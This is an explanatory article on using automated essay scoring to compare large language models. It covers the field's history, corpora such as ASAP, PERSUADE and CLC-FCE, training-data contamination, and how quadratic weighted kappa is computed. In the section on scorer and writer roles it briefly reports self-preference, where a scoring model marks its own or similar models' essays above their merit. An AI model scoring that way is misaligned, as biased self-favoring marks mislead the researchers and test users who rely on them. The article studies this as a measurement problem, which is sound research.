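# Automated essay scoring as a testbed for comparing large language models

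## What automated essay scoring is and why it suits comparing language models

Automated essay scoring (AES) is the marking of essays by computer, usually to match the marks trained human raters would give. Testing companies began using it in the late 1990s to cut the cost of marking large examinations. It is now also used to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because public collections of student essays already exist, together with the questions, marking rules and human marks. Researchers can have several models mark the same essays and see which model's marks are closest to the human ones, or give the models only the questions and have them write essays.

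An essay prompt is the question or task given to the writer. A rubric describes what earns each mark. Raters train on the rubric before they mark, and large testing programs usually have two people read every essay. A holistic score is one mark for the whole essay, while a trait score is a separate mark for one aspect, such as organization or grammar.

For example, the first essay set in ASAP, the most widely used public collection, asks students to write a letter to their local newspaper persuading readers of their view on whether computers benefit society. The rubric runs from 1 to 6. A letter that scores 1 offers minimal support for its position at best, while one that scores 6 has fully elaborated reasons, specific details, strong organization and fluent transitions.

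Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, a position paper on the state of the field, reprint one of these letters and explain why it deserves a 3. The student thinks computers are good for people because they help with school research, provide entertainment such as social networks and music, and let people talk to others far away. The spelling is poor, and the student writes "so as you can see" three times. Li and Ng point out that the letter takes a position and has a recognizable structure, but it lists websites without explaining how computers improve anyone's entertainment, and the ideas inside each point barely connect. The letter is addressed to a newspaper, but it is unclear what the student wants the editor to do. Another rater could argue for a 2, since the rubric mentions "list-like details" at that level and the letter has many. A scoring program has to reproduce judgments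 like these.

### From punched cards to written instructions

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist who had taught high school English, began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the method. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured thirty features of each, including average word length and the number of words, commas and spelling errors. Multiple regression then gave the weights for these features that best predicted the teachers' marks. Page called the qualities that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, "trins" (for intrinsic), and their countable stand-ins "proxes" (for approximation).

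Page then tried the weights on 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the program) and asked in the heading which one was the computer. All the correlations fell between 0.44 and 0.61, and the program did not stand out. This was a low bar in one respect, since it is not very hard to resemble teachers who correlate with each other at only around 0.5. Page soon put the project aside, at a time when personal computers did not exist and students mostly wrote by hand (Education Week, 1995).

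That had changed by the 1990s, when several scoring programs came into use. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, has used one called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) described a version that replaced the original's sixty-odd features (measured properties of the text) with a short list that a teacher would recognize: errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, style, organization, development and vocabulary. The organization feature compared each essay with a standard five-paragraph plan, so an essay lost points for a missing conclusion but gained none for a fourth main point. Attali and Burstein, who both worked at ETS, acknowledged that such systems do not read or understand essays as people do. The GMAT, a business school admission test, used e-rater only alongside a human rater.

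In 2012, the Hewlett Foundation offered $100,000 through the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) for software that could reliably mark essays in state tests. Marking by hand was slow and expensive, so many school systems used multiple-choice questions instead. Nine testing companies first demonstrated their products, and an open contest followed on the website Kaggle. Quillen (2012), in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced*, reported that the eleven members of the three winning teams had backgrounds in fields such as particle physics, computer science and data analysis. People from outside education could compete when they had enough marked essays to learn from.

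A study of the companies' products by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner concluded that the software marked about as well as people, and the press reported this. *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) disputes the conclusion on several grounds. In four of the eight essay sets, the raters had judged only whether students understood a text and had ignored the quality of the writing. In those sets, the official mark was also the higher of the two raters' marks, which favored software that could learn to round up. (For the letters about computers, the official mark is the sum of two ratings, so it runs from 2 to 12 rather than 1 to 6.) The essays and marks became public, and Li and Ng note that this corpus, ASAP, was still the main one for testing scorers more than ten years later.

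From about 2016, researchers increasingly let neural networks learn their own features. Some later scorers fine-tuned BERT, a model already trained on general text, by training it further on marked essays. Scorers trained on essays from one prompt often did considerably worse on another, so a new prompt required more human marking, the expense that the software was supposed to remove.

Large language models offer a way around this, because they can follow written directions. The researcher writes instructions that contain the task, the rubric and the scale, and the model returns a mark. This is called zero-shot scoring if the instructions contain no marked essays, and few-shot scoring if they include a handful as examples. Unlike fine-tuning, neither method alters the model. In 2024 Li and Ng judged that scoring from instructions was still less accurate than fine-tuning, and that minor changes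 in the wording of the instructions could shift the results a good deal.

The evidence since then is uneven. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which agreement between language models and human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many results fell below 0.70, the level testing programs require before using a scorer. This spread is a reason to compare specific models, instructions, and essays rather than ask whether language models in general can mark essays.

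### Four reasons for using the task

In their 2024 survey *Automated Essay Scoring*, which has the same main title as their position paper, Li and Ng suggested that the task could be an interesting testbed for machine learning researchers. Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) used it that way in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide*, to compare models that anyone can download with commercial ones.

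Their comparison rests on how much a model's maker releases:

- A closed model, such as GPT-4, is available only through its maker's service.
- An open-weight model, such as Llama 3, comes with its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Oketch and colleagues call these models simply "open".
- An open-source model, such as OLMo, comes with its training data and training code as well.

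Essays that have been on the internet since 2012 may have ended up in a model's training data along with their marks, a problem called contamination. Researchers can search the training data for them only if the model is open-source.

Oketch and colleagues chose essay scoring because researchers have studied it extensively, it involves writing in answer to a prompt, large sets of human essays with demographic information are readily available, and the rubrics are well defined. These are good reasons, but each is less conclusive than it might seem.

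Automated essay scoring has been studied for sixty years, so anyone testing a new model can compare it with older scorers and knows roughly how well two human raters agree. Past mistakes are also documented. In 2006, Attali and Burstein warned that a program that looks only at an essay's length can agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with each other, even though it is clearly not valid. The warning still applies. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* tested open-weight models on a newer version of ASAP and found that length alone beat every model once a few dozen human-marked essays had been used to adjust the scale.

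A long literature doesn't show that a good result will carry over to other essays, though. Li and Ng complain that many recent studies tested their scorers only on ASAP. Its writers were American students in grades 7 to 10, most of them probably native English speakers, while many people who take tests such as TOEFL are still learning English and make different kinds of mistakes. The link between length and marks may also come from time limits, in which case it could disappear with homework essays that all have to be about 500 words.

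A researcher can give a model the exact essay prompt the students had, so one corpus can test a model's writing as well as its marking. Oketch and colleagues did this, and showed the models no sample essays, to keep conditions close to the students'.

Students and language models still write under very different conditions. A student in a timed test has perhaps an hour and can't look anything up. The rubric is also a problem, because a strong current model might well earn a 5 or a 6, at the top of a middle school scale, for nearly every letter about computers. The marks would then be of little use for judging which of two strong models writes better. Some of the ASAP prompts hardly call for an essay. One asks students to use a passage they have read to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building. Perelman, who took his only programming class in 1967, is fairly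 confident that he could write a program to mark these answers very well by counting key words and phrases.

Essay corpora can supply human marks and, in some cases, demographic information about the writers. Oketch and colleagues used 12,979 essays from ASAP and 2,466 from FCE, a corpus of writing by learners of English. Samples this large let researchers examine errors by essay prompt or level of mark, as well as on average. If a corpus also records who the writers were, researchers can check whether a model marks some groups more harshly than others. The PERSUADE corpus, which The Learning Agency distributes, gives holistic scores along with each student's grade level, race or ethnicity and economic background. For French language certificates, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by language, gender or task, but this finding came from a core set of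 essays on which human raters strongly agreed, and results might differ for harder cases.

Not every corpus has such records. Oketch and colleagues took their demographic information from FCE alone, so their fairness results do not cover the American students in ASAP. More fundamentally, these checks assume that the human marks are correct. If the raters marked one group too low and a model reproduced those marks, the check would find no bias. Attali and Burstein cited earlier warnings that human raters are "highly fallible" and make a poor final standard for a machine.

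**Defined rubrics.** A rubric can go straight into the scoring instructions, so every model and every rater works from the same description. This also makes zero-shot scoring possible. But models and raters may not apply the description to the same standard. Human raters learn what "minimal elaboration" means partly from training and sample essays, while a zero-shot model gets only the phrase. In their survey, Li and Ng report that ChatGPT, with the rubric in its instructions, did considerably worse than scorers trained on marked essays. They took this as a sign that language models interpret rubrics quite differently from people. The models in that experiment are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the gap. A current model may still be applying its own idea of good writing, and high agreement with human raters can't rule this out.

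Rubrics also differ in what they reward. Two of the ASAP sets reserve the top mark for answers that show an understanding of the complexities of a text. Marking those answers well is evidence that a model can judge reading comprehension, but very little evidence that it can judge prose.

### Scorer and writer

One of the two roles a model can take in this testbed is scoring essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) treats each model as an independent rater, gives it the essay and the rubric, and compares its marks with the consensus of the human raters. Besides agreement, it measures severity, which is how far a scorer's marks are below the human marks on average, or above them if the scorer is lenient. A model can put all the essays in the right order and still be too severe, for example by giving every essay exactly one mark less than the human raters do.

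As a writer, the model answers the essay prompt itself, and then someone has to mark the result. This makes a full comparison larger than it first appears:

| | People mark | Language models mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Students' essays** | How closely trained raters agree, the usual yardstick for a machine | How good each model is as a scorer |
| **Models' essays** | How good each model is as a writer | Whether scorers favor text by models, including their own |

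The corpus usually includes human marks for the students' essays. Having models mark those essays costs little, and most studies do it. Having people mark the models' essays is expensive because it means hiring and training raters. A language model could mark them instead, but it may show self-preference, a tendency to mark its own or similar models' text above its merit. Suppose a model gives an average of 5 to essays by another model and 3 to essays by students. The other model's essays may be better, or the scorer may favor prose that resembles its own. The obvious way to find out is to have people mark the same essays. Oketch and colleagues found that models tended to rate text by models above text by people, but they had no human marks for the models' essays, so either explanation could account for their result.

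A model that writes essays well doesn't necessarily score them well, or the reverse. It could write fluent letters about computers and still be unable to tell an essay that deserves a 3 from one that deserves a 4. A small model fine-tuned for scoring may mark very well without being able to write a paragraph.

### How this differs from other tests

Many tests of language models have one right answer per question, as multiple-choice exams and arithmetic problems do. Marking them takes little work and leaves little room for argument, but this method works only for questions with a known right answer. Testing specialists call an essay prompt a constructed-response item, which Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, defines as a question where the test taker must supply the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Perelman adds that writing is an act of communication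 and can't be judged like the answer to a math problem.

The other common method is the preference vote, in which a person reads two models' responses to the same request and picks the better one. Many such votes produce a ranking. This works for any kind of text, including requests that no examiner would think of. But the voters usually have no rubric and no training, and each may value something different. The votes also only rank the models relative to each other, so all of them could be bad at the task.

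An essay mark falls somewhere between the two. It is based on a written standard, so it can indicate that a piece of writing is weak, not only that it is weaker than another, but it is still an opinion. If a model gives the letter about computers a 4 and the human raters gave it a 3, there is no answer key to check. The most a researcher can do is find out how often two trained people would have disagreed by as much.

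## Choosing the essays: the public corpora and their weaknesses

Most researchers who compare language models on essay scoring choose from a small set of public essay collections. Collections differ in the length of the essays, the rubric, how often two trained raters disagree about an essay, and how much is known about the writers.

American school students wrote the essays in about half of these corpora. ASAP, from the 2012 competition, is the best known. *ASAP++* (Mathias and Bhattacharyya, 2018) kept the same essays and added trait scores where ASAP had none. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAP 2.0, a new collection that addresses the original's faults. PERSUADE 2.0, described in *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, contains only argumentative essays.

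Learners of English wrote the essays in the other corpora. *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus* (Crossley, Tian and colleagues) contains essays by American school students who were still learning the language. *A New Dataset and Method for Automatically Grading ESOL Texts* (Yannakoudakis, Briscoe and Medlock, 2011) released CLC-FCE, a set of answers from Cambridge's First Certificate in English exam, so that researchers could test scorers on the same data. *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) is a similar release of essays from the TOEFL test. *DREsS* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains essays from university English classes. *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 2024) comes from a website where learners practice writing and get automatic feedback.

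A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the corpus's abstract or release page.

| Corpus | Essays | Writers | Essay prompts | Marks and raters | Demographic fields | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | About 13,000 | US students, grades 7–10 | 8 | Holistic, from 0–3 to 0–60; two raters | None | Kaggle competition terms |
| ASAP++ | Same essays | Same students | 8 | Traits, from 0–3 to 1–6; mostly one rater | None | Non-commercial research |
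| ASAP 2.0 | About 25,000 | US secondary students | 7 | Holistic, 1–6 | Gender, race/ethnicity, economic, English-learner and disability status | CC BY |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | Over 25,000 | US students, grades 6–12 | 15 | Holistic, 1–6, plus ratings of each part of the argument | Gender, race/ethnicity, grade, English-learner and disability status; economic status for some | CC BY 4.0 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | US English learners, grades 8–12 | 29 or 44 | Holistic and six traits, 1–5; two raters | Gender, race/ethnicity, grade, economic status | "Open source" |
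| CLC-FCE | 1,244 scripts, two answers each | Exam candidates from around the world | Well over 8 | 0–40 per script; 97 scripts have extra marks | First language, age bracket | Non-commercial, no redistribution |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 | Test takers with 11 first languages | 8 | Low, medium or high; two raters | First language, gender | Linguistic Data Consortium |
| DREsS | 48,900, about 40,000 of them synthetic | University students learning English | — | Content, organization and language, 1–5 each | — | — |
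| Write & Improve | 5,050 final essays, 23,000 with drafts | 766 learners of English | — | Proficiency level of the final version | — | Non-commercial, no redistribution |

Published counts don't always match. The Learning Agency's *Datasets* puts PERSUADE at just over 14,000 essays and ASAP 2.0 at about 24,000. Crossley, Tian and colleagues report 29 prompts for ELLIPSE, but their average of 147.3 essays per prompt implies 44 prompts for the corpus's 6,482 essays. They had 44 prompts before they dropped any essays. Published comparisons should give the corpus version and the exact number of essays.

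### What ASAP contains

The public part of ASAP has eight essay prompts. The counts and average lengths here come from Mathias and Bhattacharyya, and the marks are the official overall marks.

| | Task | Essays | Average words | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter on the effects of computers | 1,785 | 350 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Essay on censorship in libraries | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 |
| 3 | How the setting affects a cyclist in a passage | 1,726 | 150 | 0–3 |
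| 4 | Why an author ends a story as she does | 1,772 | 150 | 0–3 |
| 5 | The mood of a memoir | 1,805 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 6 | Obstacles to docking airships | 1,800 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 7 | Story about patience | 1,569 | 300 | 0–30 |
| 8 | Story about laughter | 723 | 650 | 0–60 |

More than half of the corpus, 7,103 of 12,980 essays, consists of answers of around 150 words about a passage. Only prompts 1 and 2 ask for an argument, so a single average over the corpus is a weak measure of how well a model judges writing.

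The scoring scales differ as much as the tasks. A 3 is near the top of the scale for the airship question and near the bottom for the story about laughter, so pooling the marks into one agreement figure is risky. The rubrics also differ by prompt, so a scorer that has learned one has not learned the others.

Before publishing the essays, the organizers used a program to replace names and other personal details with tags such as @PERSON1. Blanchard and colleagues call the program "fairly aggressive" and note that it also removed most other capitalized words. The letter about computers that Li and Ng reprint opens with "@CAPS1 opinion about computers", where the student presumably wrote "My opinion". In a copy of ASAP on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, a student writing about the cyclist worries that "there @MONTH1 be a car around this next turn", evidently because the program took the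 word "may" for the month.

The original raters read the essays as the students wrote them, but a language model scoring ASAP today reads versions that contain tags, which it may treat as errors. Mathias and Bhattacharyya told their annotators not to penalize the tags and to read @PERSON1 as Joe or Jane, and a researcher can put the same advice in the scoring instructions. The tags are harder to deal with in blind comparisons of students' essays with essays written by models. Judges will know that an essay containing @CAPS1 came from a student unless the researcher has first replaced every tag with ordinary words.

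ASAP has no information about individual writers. Mathias and Bhattacharyya state that all were native speakers of English, but the public files have no field for language, so users cannot check this.

ASAP++ looks like a good way to test trait scoring, but its annotation procedure biased the trait scores toward the holistic ones. Three annotators who had studied or were studying English at master's level marked the essays for the six prompts that had only holistic scores, with one annotator per essay. If a trait score was two or more points away from either original rater's score, a second annotator also marked the essay, and the team kept the trait score closer to the holistic one. This happened with about a sixth of the essays. Mathias and Bhattacharyya defend the procedure by citing the high correlation (nearly 0.9) between trait and holistic scores on the two prompts where ASAP already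 had both.

The procedure still pulls the trait scores toward the holistic score. Trait scores should pick out an essay with excellent organization and terrible spelling, but that kind of essay is also the most likely to trigger the second reading. A model that agrees with ASAP++ on organization may therefore only be reproducing the holistic score. Most essays also had only one annotator, so there is hardly any data on human–human agreement on traits to compare the model with.

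ASAP 2.0 replaces the original essays rather than adding to them. All of its essays are arguments that draw on source texts, and the release includes those texts, so a model can read what the students read. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues also used consistent rubrics and added demographic information about the writers. These changes make a result on ASAP 2.0 much easier to interpret than one on ASAP. However, the corpus is less varied, and because it contains only source-based arguments, it cannot be used to test whether a model can mark a story.

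The Learning Agency distributes both ASAP 2.0 and PERSUADE under a CC BY license, which allows any reuse, including commercial use, with credit to the source. A copy of the ASAP 2.0 competition data on Hugging Face is labeled non-commercial, so it is better to rely on the distributor's license. Both corpora contain source-based arguments by American secondary students. A researcher who fine-tunes a scorer on one and tests it on the other should first search for essays that appear in both.

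### What the learner corpora contain

Researchers have used CLC-FCE for fairness tests. Each script in the corpus contains one candidate's answers to two tasks, such as a letter, a report or a short story. This is presumably why Oketch and colleagues counted 2,466 essays in a corpus of 1,244 scripts. According to Yannakoudakis and colleagues, each script comes with the question prompts and the candidate's grades, native language and age.

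The only personal details are the candidate's native language and age. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CLC FCE Dataset, version 1.1* lists the same two fields, with age as a bracket. Neither description mentions gender, race, ethnicity or income. A researcher could group the candidates into speakers of Asian and European languages, for example, but a finding about these language groups would not be a finding about ethnicity.

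The marks in CLC-FCE have changed as well. Yannakoudakis and colleagues used marks from 1 to 40, statistically adjusted for inconsistency among examiners. In May 2026 Cambridge released version 1.1, which fills in missing scores, corrects wrongly transcribed ones and puts all the marks on a scale of 0–20 per answer and 0–40 per script. Agreement figures from older studies are therefore not directly comparable with those from the new version.

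Human–human agreement is available for only the 97 test scripts in this corpus, which four senior examiners re-marked. Their marks correlated with the official ones at about 0.80 on average. With so few scripts, a small difference between two models may easily be due to chance.

TOEFL11 has nearly ten times as many writers, but its marks are coarse. Two raters gave each essay a mark from 1 to 5, and a third rater marked it if they were more than a point apart. Blanchard and colleagues then reduced the combined marks to low (up to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 and above). Of the 12,100 essays, 6,568 are medium, so a scorer that calls every essay medium is right 54% of the time. The three levels also hide moderately harsh marking, since a model that marks every essay half a point too low could still put many in the right group.

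TOEFL11's strength is its range of first languages, with 1,100 essays for each of eleven languages. But marks differ a lot between the language groups, and raters marked 296 of the Arabic speakers' essays as low and only 15 of the German speakers'. A fairness test has to compare essays with the same human mark, or differences in proficiency will look like bias. Crossley, Tian and colleagues note that TOEFL11 also includes the writers' gender.

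ELLIPSE, by contrast, has detailed marks and a selected group of essays. Crossley, Tian and colleagues began with 8,890 essays, which 26 trained raters marked for overall English proficiency and six traits. Agreement before discussion was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of exact agreement) of 0.599 overall and 0.518 for vocabulary. The team then used a Rasch analysis to estimate the level of each essay and the severity of each rater together, and dropped 2,408 essays, more than a quarter of the total, because their marks did not fit these estimates.

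ELLIPSE leaves out essays that people found hard to mark consistently, which gives a model more consistent marks to match. Markers in a real exam have to score such essays too, so a scorer will probably look better on ELLIPSE than it would in use. The rubric also measures command of English, not the quality of an argument, and its top level is "native-like facility".

DREsS contains 48,900 samples, but Yoo and colleagues made about 40,000 of them by deliberately damaging good essays. They took others from older corpora and converted the scores to a common scale. The synthetic samples may help train a scorer, but no rater has marked them, so only the human-marked essays are suitable for measuring agreement with people.

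The Write & Improve corpus is unusual in including drafts. Learners revised their essays after automatic feedback, and examiners then gave each final version a level on the Common European Framework, a six-level scale of language proficiency. The final versions average only about 150 words, and they show what learners can write with help from software rather than unaided in an exam.

Cambridge's licenses can rule out some comparisons. For both of its corpora, Cambridge asks researchers to use only models they run themselves or commercial services that do not keep the data for training. The Write & Improve license also forbids using the corpus to evaluate a commercial product, "directly or indirectly". A comparison that includes a company's closed model arguably does that, even in an academic paper, so a researcher should ask permission before starting.

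### Li and Ng's case against relying on ASAP

Surprisingly many studies use ASAP alone despite these alternatives. Li and Ng attribute this partly to the difficulty of building a corpus. News articles and tweets are easy to collect in bulk, while classroom essays may take several instructors many years to gather. Trained experts must also mark the essays, because crowd workers do not do it reliably. Li and Ng urge organizations with many essays, such as ETS, to release more of them, or at least models trained on them.

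Li and Ng also suspect that the field has overfitted ASAP, meaning that researchers have repeatedly adjusted their scorers to suit the peculiarities of that one corpus. Nobody knows how far this has gone, because few people have studied those peculiarities. Li and Ng ask, for instance, what share of ASAP's persuasive essays are actually persuasive. If nearly all of them are, a scorer can do well without learning to recognize a bad argument, and it will then fail on essays where the quality of the argument is the main difference between a 2 and a 5.

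They recommend testing on at least one more public corpus, preferably CLC-FCE, which was written by learners of English, or ICLE++, where students wrote without a time limit and length may matter less. This is also good advice for language models, for a slightly different reason. A zero-shot model has not been fitted to ASAP in the usual way, but the researcher may have rewritten the scoring instructions many times while checking the ASAP results, which has much the same effect.

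Schools want scorers that can handle a new essay prompt without new human marks. Researchers usually test for this with a leave-one-prompt-out design, in which they train a scorer on seven ASAP prompts, test it on the eighth, and repeat until each prompt has been the test prompt.

Li and Ng doubt that the design makes sense on ASAP. If the stories about laughter are the test set, only 1,569 of the 12,257 training essays, about one in eight, are stories. The rest are arguments and short answers about passages, and their rubrics reward different things. Learning to look for facts about airship moorings, for example, does not help a scorer judge a story about laughter.

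Most such scorers also receive neither the essay prompt nor the rubric, so they lack information about what the new task requires. Li and Ng give the example of an essay on whether to abolish capital punishment. Scoring it well requires telling strong arguments on that subject from weak ones, which a scorer can't learn from student essays about computers or libraries.

In another 2024 paper, *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng matched the best results on this test with a simple network that used only measured features of the essays. They take this as a sign that complex neural models may be unnecessary. It could also mean that the test mostly rewards general properties, such as length, that good essays share whatever the prompt. That would be a further weakness, because the test would not detect a model that was better at judging content.

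Much of this criticism does not apply to zero-shot language models, because they learn nothing from the other seven prompts and their instructions contain the rubric for the eighth. However, comparing a zero-shot model with a leave-one-prompt-out scorer is still a problem, because only the model receives the rubric and the two are therefore performing different tasks. Few-shot scoring has a similar weakness if the example essays come from another prompt with a different rubric.

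A fairer test keeps the kind of essay and the rubric the same and changes only the prompt. ASAP is poorly suited to this because its only two argumentative prompts use different scales. PERSUADE has fifteen, and a researcher can hold out one at a time as long as essays that draw on source texts are kept separate from those that don't. ASAP 2.0 also works. CLC-FCE is already split this way, with training scripts from 2000, test scripts from 2001, and no prompts shared between the two years.

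### Contamination

ASAP has been public since 2012, and the copy on Hugging Face lists each essay in the same row as its marks. Li and Ng print a whole ASAP letter in their position paper and state that it deserves a 3. Hugging Face also has CLC-FCE scripts with their marks and the writers' first languages, although Cambridge forbids users to post the corpus there. Crossley, Tian and colleagues put 60% of ELLIPSE on Kaggle in 2022. The makers of any current model could have collected all of this from the web.

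A model trained on an ASAP essay has not necessarily memorized it. The essay may have appeared once among trillions of words and left nothing usable, or the model may have memorized the essay but not its score. These possibilities need separate tests.

To test whether a model has memorized the essays, a researcher can give it the first half of one and ask it to continue word for word. Anonymization tags such as @CAPS1 rarely appear in other text, so a model that puts the right tags in the right places was almost certainly trained on ASAP. If the model's training data is public, the researcher can also search it for sentences from the essays.

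Memorization of the marks is harder to detect, because a model that judges essays well will also produce the right mark. Essays whose published mark is wrong are therefore the useful ones. CLC-FCE has some, because Cambridge transcribed marks badly in the first release and corrected them in version 1.1. A model that returns the old marks more often than the corrected ones has probably memorized them. Cambridge does not give the number of corrections, and there may be too few for a firm answer. With any corpus, a researcher could delete most of the evidence from a strong essay, have raters mark it again, and see whether the model still gives the original mark.

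In existing results, models' zero-shot agreement with the raters is often far from perfect. A model that could recall the marks would agree almost perfectly, so wholesale recall looks unlikely, at least in the models tested.

A weaker kind of contamination could still distort a comparison. A model trained on a lot of ASAP might have learned roughly what marks the letters about computers usually got, which would help it use the scale correctly but not judge any particular letter. If one company's training data included the corpus and another's didn't, the first company's model would have an advantage unrelated to its ability to mark.

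New or private essays would give stronger evidence about contamination than any of these tests. The cleanest design is to have students answer one of the old prompts under supervision, so that they cannot use a language model, and have raters mark the essays with the old rubric and training materials. A researcher can then compare each model's agreement with the raters on the public and new essays. If agreement is about the same on both, contamination is not helping the model much.

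A drop on the new essays is harder to interpret, because they may just be more difficult to mark. In that case, agreement between human markers will have fallen too, so only a drop clearly larger than the human one points to contamination. The researcher also has to keep the new essays off the internet and send them only to services that do not store them, or the test will work only once.

Even then, a model might benefit from having seen the old prompt and its rubric, which are as public as the essays. A new prompt removes that advantage, but a change in agreement might then come from the prompt itself. With enough money, the solution is to collect essays on both prompts.

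### Matching the corpus to the question

The choice should start from what the comparison is supposed to find out.

To measure how well models score essays, a researcher needs essays and a rubric close to those of the intended use, plus a measure of how well human raters agree on the same essays. ASAP 2.0 or PERSUADE is a sensible main corpus for school essays in English, with ELLIPSE or CLC-FCE as a check on writing by English learners. ASAP is still useful for comparing a new model with older published results, if the study reports a separate result for each prompt. When much depends on the outcome, as in deciding whether to use a model in an exam, a few hundred new essays are more useful than another public corpus.

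A fairness study needs a corpus with demographic data on the writers, which rules out ASAP and ASAP++. PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0 allow comparisons by race or ethnicity, gender, English-learner status and economic background. The Learning Agency judged entries to one competition on PERSUADE partly by their fairness across most of these groups. For comparisons by first language, TOEFL11 has large groups of equal size, while CLC-FCE has more finely graded scores but few writers. Results on CLC-FCE alone cannot support claims about gender or ethnicity.

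For testing how well models write, the essay prompts matter more than the marks. A model should get everything the students had, including any source texts and the time or word limit, and the task should leave room for one good essay to be better than another. The short-answer prompts in ASAP leave too little room for that. The independent tasks in PERSUADE and the TOEFL11 prompts are better choices because they need no background reading. The Learning Agency also distributes AIDE, a corpus of 10,000 essays by students and language models on the same seven prompts. It was designed for detecting machine-written text, so researchers who want to know which essays are better will have to pay people to mark them.

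## Measuring agreement with human raters

Most essay scoring studies use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) to measure how well a model's marks match those of human raters. QWK combines several kinds of error into one figure, and the easiest way to understand it is to compute it for a few essays.

### Computing quadratic weighted kappa

QWK compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement that chance would produce. Li and Ng give the formula as

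QWK = 1 − (Σ Wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ Wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

where i is the human mark, j is the model's mark, and the sums run over every combination of the two.

- O is the observed count, the number of essays with human mark i and model mark j.
- E is the count to expect if someone shuffled the model's marks at random among the essays. To get it, multiply the number of essays with human mark i by the number with model mark j, then divide by the total number of essays.
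- W is the weight, (i − j)² / (N − 1)², where N is the number of possible marks. An error of two marks therefore counts four times as much as an error of one. The divisor (N − 1)² appears above and below the line and cancels, so a hand calculation can ignore it.

Suppose human raters give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each model score is one point below the human score, so each squared difference is 1 and the observed disagreement, their sum, is 4.

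The chance disagreement is calculated by comparing every human mark with every model mark. The human mark 2 differs from the model marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 by 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. The totals for the human marks 3, 4 and 5 are 6, 14 and 30, which brings the sum to 56 over sixteen pairings. A random shuffle uses four of the sixteen, so the chance disagreement is 56 / 4 = 14. The observed disagreement is 4, so QWK is 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71.

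The correlation between the two columns is a perfect 1, because the model's marks rise exactly in step with the human ones. The model got the order right and the level wrong. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that separates the two:

QWK ≈ r × 2σₘσₕ / (σₘ² + σₕ² + (μₘ − μₕ)²)

Here r is the correlation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's marks (m) and the human marks (h). In the example, r is 1, both variances are 1.25 and the means differ by 1, which gives 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71 again. The fraction is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the two columns have the same mean and spread. QWK therefore never exceeds the correlation.

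When comparing models, it matters whether a model's marks are too high or too low overall or put the essays in the wrong order. A researcher with some human marks can often correct the overall level afterwards, but adjusting the scale won't fix the order.

### Why pooling essay prompts misleads

When essay prompts have different scales, as in ASAP, computing a single QWK over all the essays can make a useless scorer look excellent. Suppose there are two prompts with two essays each. On Prompt A the human marks are 1 and 2, and the model gives 2 and 1. On Prompt B the human marks are 30 and 40, and the model gives 40 and 30. The model ranks both pairs backwards. On Prompt A the observed disagreement is 2 and the disagreement expected by chance is 1, so QWK is 1 − 2/1 = −1, the lowest possible value. QWK on Prompt B is also −1, but a single QWK over all four essays is about 0.91.

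Pooling the four essays gives an observed disagreement of 1 + 1 + 100 + 100 = 202. The chance disagreement is 2,345.5, which includes pairings across the prompts, such as a human mark of 1 with a model mark of 40. Pooled QWK is 1 − 202/2,345.5, or 0.91. The model gets this figure just by using small numbers on the prompt with the small scale, as its scoring instructions would tell it to.

The remedy is per-prompt QWK, the average of the coefficients computed for each prompt. A study should state which figure it reports. Oketch and colleagues, for example, published two conflicting QWK tables.

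Per-prompt QWK is unstable for prompts with few essays. Suppose human raters give four essays marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives the same marks except for a 3 on the last essay. QWK is 0.50. If there are forty essays, ten at each mark, and the model makes the same single mistake, QWK is 0.96. A plain average across prompts also gives a prompt with 50 essays as much influence as one with 1,800. If the raters and the model give every essay on a prompt the same mark, such as 3, the formula divides zero by zero and QWK is undefined.

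ASAP has enough essays per prompt for this not to matter much, but ELLIPSE and CLC-FCE spread fewer essays over more prompts. One solution is to set a minimum number of essays per prompt in advance and report how many prompts it excludes. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* did this for a related calculation, correlating language features with marks only on prompts with more than 100 essays.

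### What the other measures miss

Three hypothetical models show how the common measures differ. All three score the same four essays, which human raters scored 2, 3, 4 and 5. The severe model is the one from the worked example. The jumbled model swaps the scores of neighboring essays, and the squeezed model uses only the middle of the scale.

| | Severe: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Jumbled: 3, 2, 5, 4 | Squeezed: 3, 3, 4, 4 |
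|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
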